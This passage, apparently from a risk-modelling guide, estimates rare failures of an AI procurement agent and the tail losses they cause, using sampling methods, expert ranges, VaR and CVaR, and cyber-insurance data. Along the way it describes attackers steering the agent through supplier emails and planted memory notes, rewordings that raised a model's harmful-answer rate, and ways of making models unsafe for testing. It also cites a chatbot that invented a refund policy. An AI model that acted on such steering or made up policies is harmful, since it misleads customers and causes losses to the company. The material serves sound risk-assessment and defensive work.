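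Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tried this on five openly available models. They created the unsafe versions by altering the models' internal activity, and matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. Their direct samples also show that a single run can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but after 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

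The method needs access to the model's parameters and a reliable way to recognise a failure. Angell and colleagues used it only on single replies. Long tasks are harder because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains, the weight for a whole sequence is the product of the weights for its parts. If the two models differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 steps, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000, and a few runs can then dominate the estimate. If the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the real model does produce, the estimate will usually be too low.

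Yang and colleagues train the unsafe version to limit this problem. In the setting that was easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. But they tested it on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and on events such as the appearance of particular words, which are much simpler than the destruction of a backup.

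Reichherzer and colleagues instead reverse the changes safety training made to a model until the failure becomes common. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs and a light preliminary scan, they estimated rates down to about one in 100,000. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method requires the model from before and after safety training, with full access to the probabilities of both, which developers have but their customers usually don't.

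#### Sampling risky inputs

The manufacturer can apply the same idea to its inputs without access to the model's weights. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the formula, in which *p* is how often an input occurs in real use and *q* is how often it occurs in the test.

Suppose 1% of supplier emails ask for a change of bank details, and the company devotes half of its 3,000 tests to them. Each failure on such an email gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. If the agent fails on six of the 1,500, these emails add 6 × 0.02 ÷ 3,000 to the estimated failure rate, or four failures per 100,000 supplier emails. If the company had chosen all 3,000 emails at random, it would have tested only about 30 requests to change bank details and probably seen no failures on them.

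The other 1,500 tests found no failures, which puts the upper limit on their failure rate at 0.2%, or 200 failures per 100,000 emails. The company now has a good estimate of the danger it knew about, but its limit for everything else is weaker than 3,000 random emails would have given. It should keep a random sample alongside the targeted one.

### What carries over to a working agent

All these methods work best for accidents in routine work, such as misread invoices, because next month's invoices will mostly resemble last month's. They work much less well for attacks. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and they did not study adversaries who adapt. Attackers choose their emails deliberately, so if one email in 100,000 would defeat the agent, an attacker who finds it can send it right away. An attacker can also keep trying variations,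 as the earlier figures on repeated attempts show.

Small changes in wording may greatly raise the chance of a failure. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to make the target model comply. For one request, the most effective of 25 versions raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Testing only one version of each malicious email could therefore miss most of the risk.

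#### Changes of model and permissions

Like an attack success rate, any other failure rate applies only to the configuration tested. If the manufacturer adds a tool, the agent can fail in ways that earlier tests could not have recorded. An old estimate of how often the agent starts deployment jobs no longer applies once the manufacturer removes its permission to start them.

A change of model is easier to handle because the company can rerun old work with the new model. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's replies, has a new model write replacements and counts the failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, and finalized its predictions for GPT-5.4 before seeing how people used it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*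 reports that, for problems whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the predicted direction of change was correct 92% of the time.

The manufacturer could replay last quarter's supplier emails in an isolated copy of its systems before it accepts a new model. The copy would have to simulate realistic responses from the vendor database and payment system, because the new model may take actions the old one never tried. Replay also can't show how often the rarest failures occur, because a quarter has fewer than 1,000 invoices and even 1.3 million conversations would contain only one or two examples of a one-in-a-million failure.

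#### Tasks with many steps

A single invoice may involve 30 actions, each of which depends on the ones before. 3,000 actions without a failure may therefore come from only 100 invoices, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3% per invoice instead of 0.1% per action. At 3,750 invoices a year, that would mean up to about 110 failures.

For a failure that requires several steps in order, the risk also depends on what the agent loses when one step goes wrong. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a published test in which two older Google models attempted a dangerous four-step task. Starting from a prepared position at each step, each model failed all ten attempts. The question is how many attempts a model could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence:

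| After a failed step, the agent | Attempts covered by the test |
|---|---|
| Returns to the beginning | 169 |
| Keeps the steps it has completed | 10 |

When risks are small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance of success if all four steps must succeed in the same attempt. If progress carries over between attempts, it multiplies the chance by about 16, because the agent has more chances at each step. The procurement agent is often closer to the second case, since an attacker who has planted a false note in its memory can return a week later and work on the next step. Clearing the memory and issuing new credentials after each task would move the agent towards the first case, although a false bank account would remain in the vendor records.

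Both limits assume that the prepared positions resemble the ones an agent would reach on its own and that there is no other way to complete the task. The limits also fail if one flaw in the model makes several steps succeed together, just as a common cause can defeat several controls.

### Expert judgement with stated ranges

Some of the quantities in a threat model can't come from tests of the agent at all:

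| Quantity | Best source |
|---|---|
| Errors on routine invoices | Replay of past work |
| Chance that a known type of attack steers the agent | Repeated tests on an isolated copy |
| Chance that a clerk misses a false invoice | Harmless test invoices among the real ones |
| Time to detect a failure and revoke access | Exercises |
| Number of serious attack campaigns in a year | Expert judgement, with incident reports as a guide |
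| Chance of a new kind of attack or an unknown connection | Expert judgement |
| Chance that one flaw affects many companies in the same week | Expert judgement |

A single person's guess is a poor source for the last three rows. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more careful procedure, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert studies the same material and makes a private estimate with written reasons. The group discusses where the estimates differ, and each expert then makes a second private estimate, which doesn't have to match the others or differ from the first.

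For each quantity, the experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They need to state their confidence because a range of 1 to 10 given with 60% confidence leaves a 40% chance that the truth lies outside it, while the same range given with 95% confidence leaves only a 5% chance. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts answered questions of this kind. One model of a ransomware attack required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the manufacturer should reserve the procedure for the few numbers that affect its decisions.

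The procedure can reduce overconfidence, but it can't make up for missing knowledge. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) doubted it would work well in such a new and technical field, where experts are scarce and expensive and few understand both AI development and the area at risk. They were interested in using language models as simulated experts but noted that little evidence supports this. Since different models tend to make the same mistakes, agreement among ten simulated experts may provide little more evidence than one opinion.

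The manufacturer can then combine measured and judged figures. Suppose it wants to know how often an attacker will cause severe harm through the agent:

| Input | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious campaigns a year | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | Judgement |
| Chance that a campaign steers the agent | 10% | 30% | 60% | Tests, widened for unknown attacks |
| Chance that the remaining controls then fail | 1% | 5% | 20% | Exercises and judgement |
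| Severe incidents a year | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 1.2 | Product of the rows above |

The best guess is one incident in about 33 years, but the estimates range from one in 2,000 years to more than one a year. The extremes require all three inputs to be at their lowest or all at their highest, which is unlikely unless the experts share a mistaken assumption. Even so, reporting only the best guess would hide most of the company's uncertainty.

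The table also shows that more testing would help most with the controls, whose range spans a factor of 20, compared with a factor of 6 for steering the agent. If further exercises narrowed the range for the controls to between 3% and 8%, the highest estimate would fall from 1.2 incidents a year to about 0.5. Thousands more test emails would narrow the overall estimate less, and no test would narrow the range for the number of campaigns.

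## Estimating losses in the tail

The experts' best guess was 0.03 severe incidents a year through the procurement agent. The manufacturer can't decide how much insurance to buy or which control to pay for from that frequency alone, because one severe incident might cost $2 million and another $80 million. It has to combine how often losses happen with how large they are, and the result depends mostly on the tail, meaning the rare, most severe losses.

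### From single incidents to a year's losses

The loss in a year is the sum of the losses from that year's incidents:

*S* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ

Both the sizes and the number of incidents, *n*, vary from year to year. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, and their sizes don't depend on how many there are, then

average yearly loss = λ × average loss per incident

variance of yearly loss = λ × average squared loss per incident

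Suppose the procurement agent misreads about ten invoices a year, at $5,000 each, and just over a quarter of the severe incidents destroy both production and the backups, which gives a rate of 0.03 × 0.27, or about 0.008 a year. The company estimates that this disaster would cost $40 million, including lost output and customers' claims. On average, the misread invoices then cost $50,000 a year and the disaster $320,000. But because variance depends on the square of each loss, the disaster accounts for more than 99.99% of it. The standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $3.6 million, which is far more than the company loses in a normal year and far less than it loses in a disastrous one.

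A simulation gives the whole distribution:

1. Draw the number of incidents of each kind for one year.
2. Draw a loss for each incident.
3. Add up the losses.
4. Repeat this for 100,000 simulated years and sort the totals.

Simulation can also handle features that have no simple formula, such as an insurance policy that pays only the part of a loss between $1 million and $10 million, or a common cause that makes several losses more likely in the same year.

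### Median, mean, VaR and CVaR

To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the ordinary losses as exactly $50,000 every year and the disaster as a 0.8% yearly chance of a further $40 million. Four common summaries of this distribution give very different impressions:

| Summary | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Half of all years are no worse than this | $50,000 |
| Mean | The average over all years | $370,000 |
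| 99% value at risk (VaR) | The loss that 99% of years do not exceed | $50,000 |
| 99% conditional value at risk (CVaR) | The average loss in the worst 1% of years | About $32 million |

The VaR is so low because the disaster happens in fewer than 1% of years, which puts it just beyond the point where VaR looks. The worst 1% of years consists of 0.8 percentage points with the disaster and 0.2 without it, so the CVaR is

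(0.8 × $40.05 million + 0.2 × $0.05 million) ÷ 1 = $32.05 million.

In a simulation of 100,000 years, the 99% VaR is the 99,000th total in order of size, and the CVaR is the average of the 1,000 totals above it. About 800 of those contain the disaster. Chance variation in that number would usually move the estimated CVaR between about $30 million and $34 million. Running more simulated years would narrow this range, but it would do nothing about the uncertainty in the 0.8%, which matters far more:

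| Yearly chance of the disaster | Mean | 99% VaR | 99% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $90,000 | $50,000 | $4.05 million |
| 0.4% | $210,000 | $50,000 | $16.05 million |
| 0.8% | $370,000 | $50,000 | $32.05 million |
| 1.2% | $530,000 | $40.05 million | $40.05 million |
| 5% | $2.05 million | $40.05 million | $40.05 million |

The VaR jumps 800-fold as the chance of the disaster passes 1%. The CVaR rises in proportion to the chance up to 1% and then stops, so it is the same for a 1.2% chance as for a 5% chance. Either figure alone leaves something out, so a company should report both, along with the chance and size of the disaster. The experts' range for severe incidents also spanned a factor of 2,400, much wider than the range in the table.

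VaR can also understate the combined risk of several agents. Suppose two independent agents each carry the risk in the example. Each has a 99% VaR of $50,000, for a sum of $100,000. But the chance of at least one disaster is about 1.6%, so the 99% VaR for the pair is $40.1 million. If each department checks its own agent against a VaR limit, every agent could pass while the company is far over the limit. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because the CVaR of the combined loss is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs.

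### Heavy tails

The disaster in the example always causes the same loss, but real disasters vary in size. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large losses are rare but common enough to make up most of the total.

Statisticians often describe the losses above a high threshold *u* with the generalised Pareto distribution, because the tails of many different distributions come close to it. The chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds it by more than *y* is

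(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the probability falls as losses grow. If ξ is below zero, losses have a maximum size. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution, whose tail is fairly light. If ξ is above zero, the tail is heavy, with infinite variance once ξ reaches 0.5 and an infinite mean once it reaches 1. Many papers use the tail index α = 1/ξ instead, so a lower α means a heavier tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) combines this distribution for the size of extreme cyber damage with a Poisson model of its frequency.

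No company can lose an infinite amount, so an infinite mean needs some explanation. Take losses that start at $1 million and follow the simplest Pareto curve, and suppose that something, such as the company's total value, caps them:

| Tail index α | Losses ten times as large are | Mean and variance without a cap | Average with a $100 million cap | Average with a $1 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
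| 3 | 1,000 times rarer | Both finite | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 1.5 | 32 times rarer | Infinite variance | $2.8 million | $2.9 million |
| 0.65 | 4.5 times rarer | Both infinite | $12.5 million | $30.2 million |

With an index of 0.65, losses ten times as large are only 4.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step in size adds more to the average than the step before. The average therefore depends mainly on the cap, as does CVaR, which is an average over the tail. VaR remains finite but may be very hard to estimate. The average of past losses jumps whenever a new record loss occurs, and a company that budgets from ten quiet years will probably budget too little.

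The total harm can exceed the most the company itself can lose. If the manufacturer went bankrupt, its shareholders would lose no more than their investment, and hospitals and suppliers would bear the remaining losses.

### What the data on cyber losses show

The newest large dataset is Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which covers 69,683 cyber insurance claims in the United States for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Of these, 38,181 had recorded losses. The median loss was $83,000. One in ten exceeded $920,000, and one in 40 exceeded $5 million. The average was in the seven figures, but Verizon withheld the exact number, partly to keep it from spreading on social media.

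Larger companies had much larger losses. The median loss was about $96,000 for companies with revenue between $25 million and $250 million, a range that probably includes the manufacturer. Above $250 million, the median was about $283,000, and one loss in 40 exceeded $22 million. Costs were also concentrated among large companies in 10,402 claims that the risk-services company NetDiligence analysed. They made 2% of the claims but accounted for more than half of the costs (Carrier Management, 2025).

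Losses also vary by type of incident. About 10% of Verizon's closed claims included business interruption losses, but those losses made up 22% of the known costs. Attacks and serious faults in widely used software were 2% of claims. Their median was above $250,000, and one in 40 exceeded $100 million. Frauds that use hacked or imitated business email, often to redirect an invoice payment, had a median of around $55,000. The procurement agent can cause losses at both ends of this range because it pays invoices and can start deployment jobs.

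Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on more than 150,000 publicly known incidents. For 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000, the mean was $14 million and one loss in 20 exceeded $32 million. Among manufacturers, the median was about $1 million and one loss in 20 exceeded $42 million. A typical manufacturer had an 11.2% chance of at least one incident in the next year, up from around 2% fifteen years earlier.

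These figures allow a rough check on the 0.8% estimate. If 11.2% of manufacturers have an incident each year and 5% of incidents cost more than $42 million, the yearly chance of such a loss is 0.112 × 0.05, or about 0.56%. That figure covers every cause of cyber loss and manufacturers of every size. For companies with revenue under $100 million, only one loss in 20 exceeded $9.1 million. A 0.8% chance of losing $40 million through a single agent therefore looks pessimistic for an ordinary company of this size. It's less obviously pessimistic if supplier email can reach the company's backups through the agent. The data also end before AI models could break into hardened networks unaided, so they may understate the current risk.

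#### How reporting changes the figures

The median depends heavily on how an incident gets into the data:

| Dataset | Median | Large losses |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon: insurance claims with a recorded loss | $83,000 | 2.5% exceed $5 million |
| Cyentia: public incidents with a known loss, 2015 to 2024 | $603,000 | 5% exceed $32 million |
| Cyentia: incidents from 2024 found through news coverage | $28.5 million | 5% exceed $787 million |

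News coverage over-represents disasters. The median loss it reported for 2024 was 30 times the median in Cyentia Institute's main dataset for the same year. Most incidents in that dataset have no loss figure. The recorded losses are mostly direct costs that appear in lawsuits or company filings, so they leave out much of the indirect harm. Details of recent incidents also take a long time to emerge. The 11.2% is an upper estimate because Cyentia divides by the number of organisations already in its incident database, which excludes those that have never had a known incident.

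Insurance claims include many more small losses, but they have different biases. Verizon excluded claims that paid nothing, usually because the loss was below the deductible, and this raises the median. The data also understates the largest losses, because a policy stops paying at its limit, some kinds of cost have lower limits, and a large company may spread its cover over several policies that the dataset doesn't connect. Verizon treats its figures as a floor for the true cost. About 60% of the claims from 2025 were still open, and lawsuits can add costs years later.

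These differences can be larger than the quantity a company wants to estimate. In Cyentia's data, the worst 5% of losses exceeded a year's revenue. In Verizon's, the worst 2.5% exceeded about 7% of revenue even among small companies, which lost the most relative to their size. An analyst could make the $40 million disaster look reasonable or absurd by choosing one dataset over the other.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a global average of $4.99 million per data breach, 60 times Verizon's median. Both figures could be right, since one is an average and the other a median, and they cover different incidents.

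Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. Cyentia found a growing group of small losses from accidental disclosure and suggests that new laws requiring companies to report minor incidents may explain it. Such laws can lower the median reported loss without making anyone safer. Cyentia's trend line also gives a 2024 median of $2.9 million, while its direct figure for that year is $950,000.

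None of these datasets isolates losses from AI agents. The cyber insurer Resilience observed no incurred losses from prompt injection, misuse of agents or other AI-specific attacks in the first half of 2026, according to its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026). Most of its incurred losses (85.3%) began when a person believed a false voice, message or request. The absence of AI-specific losses is good evidence that they are not yet common among Resilience's customers, but it is much weaker evidence about the tail, because half a year of one insurer's portfolio would probably include no very rare disasters.

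#### Earlier academic estimates

Academic work had already suggested very heavy tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for the tail index of cyber losses, from studies published in 2019 and 2020. An index below 1 implies an infinite mean. A 2004 study of banks' operational losses found indices from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six were below 1, but only two were clearly below it once the study allowed for sampling error.

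No dataset can prove that a mean is infinite, as *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges, because every sample has a finite average. Different curves may also fit the same data. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found two curves that described breaches by hackers well: an extremely heavy-tailed Pareto curve with an upper limit, and a lognormal curve, which always has a finite mean. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) lists earlier studies of breach sizes that chose one or the other.

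The choice has little effect within the data and a large one beyond it. A Pareto curve and a lognormal curve can both pass exactly through Verizon's two upper figures:

| Size of loss | Share of claims on a Pareto curve | Share on a lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Above $920,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Above $5 million | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Above $40 million | 0.46% | 0.26% |
| Above $400 million | 0.07% | 0.01% |

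The two curves differ by a factor of less than two at $40 million but about seven at $400 million. The Pareto curve has a tail index of about 0.82, so its mean is infinite. A team estimating losses of $400 million should try both curves and report the difference.

### Adding a rare failure to a familiar distribution

A company that has just deployed an agent has no loss history for it, but may have years of records for the people or software that did the work before. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests starting from those records and adding a small probability of extreme failure:

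*F*(new) = (1 − ε) × *F*(familiar) + ε × *F*(extreme)

Each *F* gives the probability that a loss stays below a given size. With probability 1 − ε, the loss comes from the familiar distribution, and with probability ε it comes from a heavy-tailed one, such as a generalised Pareto. Experts first choose ε and the shape parameter ξ, and the company revises them as it collects data on the agent.

The manufacturer's example is a simple mixture, with ε at 0.8% and a fixed extreme loss of $40 million. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the fixed loss with a generalised Pareto distribution that starts at $10 million and has a scale of $15 million and a shape of 0.5, which also averages $40 million. The yearly mean stays at $370,000 and the 99% CVaR stays at about $32 million, because the worst 1% of years includes every disaster and so the CVaR depends only on their average size. However, the 99.9%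 CVaR rises from $40 million to about $150 million. A company concerned about losses that would bankrupt it needs to look at the 99.9% figure, even though the evidence for it is weaker.

Perrier tried the approach on an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. The AI versions were usually faster or more accurate, but each had a small chance of a much worse result. Expected shortfall is another name for CVaR, and the results below are in the model's own units:

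| Model | Version | Mean | 95% VaR | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | No AI | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula | AI at every stage | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain | No AI | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain | AI at every stage | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

A copula links the stages by specifying how strongly their results move together. In that model, AI lowers the mean and the VaR but raises the expected shortfall, so a manager who checked only the VaR would approve a change that increased the average loss in the worst cases. In a Markov chain model, where each stage moves between states such as normal operation and major failure, AI makes all three measures worse.

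These results are not evidence about real AI systems, because Perrier chose the inputs to illustrate the method. But they show that the way an analyst links the stages can reverse the conclusion about VaR. In his model, the supposedly extreme errors in the AI forecasts average only 3.74, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so that part of the model adds very little to the tail. A team can catch this kind of mistake by plotting the extreme component next to the ordinary one before running the simulation.

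### When there are too few tail observations

An estimated CVaR from a small sample may look reassuring because nothing bad has happened yet. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether an agent is fit for a particular job, including a rule for this situation.

In the main procedure, a company uses one set of cases to decide which of the agent's results a person should review, then tests that policy, unchanged, on a separate set. The policy passes only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate reaches the target, so an average just above the target isn't enough.

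Where some failures are much more costly than others, the company can add a limit on CVaR. It has to choose the way it measures losses, the tail level, the limit and the confidence level before it looks at the test results. Chatrath and colleagues calculate the CVaR at level *a* as the smallest value, over all possible thresholds *h*, of

*h* + (average amount by which losses exceed *h*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

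In the manufacturer's example, the best threshold is $50,000. Losses exceed it by an average of 0.008 × $40 million, or $320,000. Dividing that by 0.01 and adding the threshold gives the same $32.05 million.

To find an upper confidence bound on the CVaR, evaluators draw thousands of new samples from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the CVaR for each. The agent passes only if this bound is below the limit. Evaluators also report how many observations contributed to the tail estimate. If the sample is too small to give a reasonably precise bound, the result is "insufficient evidence", and the company must not relax the limit to get a pass.

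The requirement is hard to meet. The method's trial, on questions about patients' medical records, had 375 cases in the final test set. That can be enough to measure reliability, as the trial did, but the worst 1% would be fewer than four cases. Repeated runs of one case don't add to the total, because the method keeps all runs of a case together when it resamples.

The company should also count how many observed losses were of the severe kind it wants to rule out, because even a tail with many observations may contain none. Suppose the procurement agent handles 3,000 test invoices and its worst error costs $200. The worst 1% contains 30 invoices, but no new sample drawn from these results can contain a larger loss, so the upper bound on the CVaR can't exceed $200 per invoice. Yet the test is consistent with a severe failure rate of 0.1%, and if each such failure cost $40 million, the 99%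 CVaR would be $4 million per invoice. Since the test produced no severe losses, the verdict on them should be "insufficient evidence".

A company can't wait for enough disasters to estimate its tail losses from data. It can give the agent a narrower job in which a severe loss is impossible, or state that its estimate of the tail rests on judgement.

### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

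Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use of the most advanced AI fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025. Over that period, their incident index rose to 3.77 times its 2023 level, while their usage index rose to 19.26 times.

The result held under most changes to the data. Leaving out one data series at a time gave final ratios between 11% and 31%. Leaving out two at a time gave 36 versions, and the ratio fell in 35 of them. The exception relied entirely on disclosures by AI companies, for which the 2023 data were incomplete.

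The larger problem is that few of the measures in the indices are very relevant to agents with access to company systems. The incident index combines news reports, lawsuits, banned accounts, complaints about content and reports to a child-protection organisation. A banned account may reflect the user's conduct more than the model's reliability. The usage index combines numbers of users and messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions. They also suggest that some of the fall came from users learning where AI works well.

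One argument that the largest losses are rising relies on a series of cases. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, with tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts in dispute, and families had begun to file wrongful-death suits over AI systems. These cases are consistent with a thickening tail but don't establish one, because growing use creates more chances for an extreme loss, and the largest loss so far would tend to rise even if the distribution of losses never changed.

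If both findings are right, the effect on total losses depends on averages that nobody has measured. A fivefold rise in the average loss per incident would cancel out an 80% fall in incidents per use. The total number of incidents still rose because use grew so quickly. The manufacturer shouldn't reduce its 0.8% by four-fifths on this evidence, especially if it plans to give the agent more work.

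### Comparing two controls with uncertain figures

A sceptic could fairly call this invented precision. The 0.8% came from experts' guesses, the $40 million from a scenario, and the shape of the tail from data about other companies. A small change in the guesses could reduce the CVaR from $32.05 million to $4 million, even though the figure looks like a measurement. Managers may trust the number because it came from a simulation, and someone who wants a particular answer can choose inputs that produce it.

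The objection is right about single figures, but the manufacturer often needs to know only which of two controls to put in place first, and wide ranges may be enough for that. Suppose it has made none of its planned changes and could start by either removing the old service account or lowering the payment limit from $50,000 to $10,000.

| | Remove the old service account | Lower the payment limit |
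|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the loss it addresses | 0.1% to 3% | 1% to 10% |
| Amount it saves if that happens | $10 million to $80 million | $40,000 to $1.6 million |
| Average yearly saving | $10,000 to $2.4 million | $400 to $160,000 |
| Main cost | A few days' work | A second approval for perhaps 750 more invoices a year |

Lowering the limit on each payment to $10,000 saves $40,000 if an attacker diverts one payment of $50,000, and $1.6 million if the agent makes 40 false payments of that size before anyone can stop it.

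The ranges for the average saving overlap, so the lower payment limit could be the better choice. To estimate how likely this is, the team can draw each chance and each amount at random from its range, treating every doubling as equally likely. Removing the account saves more in about 96% of draws. The lower payment limit saves more only when the estimates for the account are near the bottom of their ranges and those for payments are near the top.

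The ranking may be even more certain than this, because the two estimates share some of their uncertainty. An email attack on either the backups or the payments requires someone to target the company and steer the agent. If the experts overestimated the number of these attacks tenfold, both savings would shrink by about the same factor, and removing the account would still rank first.

The two controls also affect the tail differently. If removing the account cut the yearly chance of the $40 million disaster from 0.8% to 0.1%, the 99% CVaR would fall from about $32 million to about $4 million. The lower payment limit would leave the CVaR at about $32 million, because the disaster doesn't involve a payment.

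Nobody needed a simulation to recommend deleting an unnecessary permission in this case. The calculation is more useful when it's less obvious which change to make first, or when someone proposes the payment limit simply because payments are the agent's main job.

Ranges are less useful when a control is expensive. Suppose the manufacturer had to keep the old account and could prevent the same disaster only with a second backup site, at $100,000 a year. The average saving would be anywhere from $10,000 to $2.4 million, so the company couldn't tell from the estimate whether the site was worth the money. It could run more exercises to narrow the range. If the answer was still unclear, the directors would have to decide how much to pay each year to avoid a loss the company might not survive.
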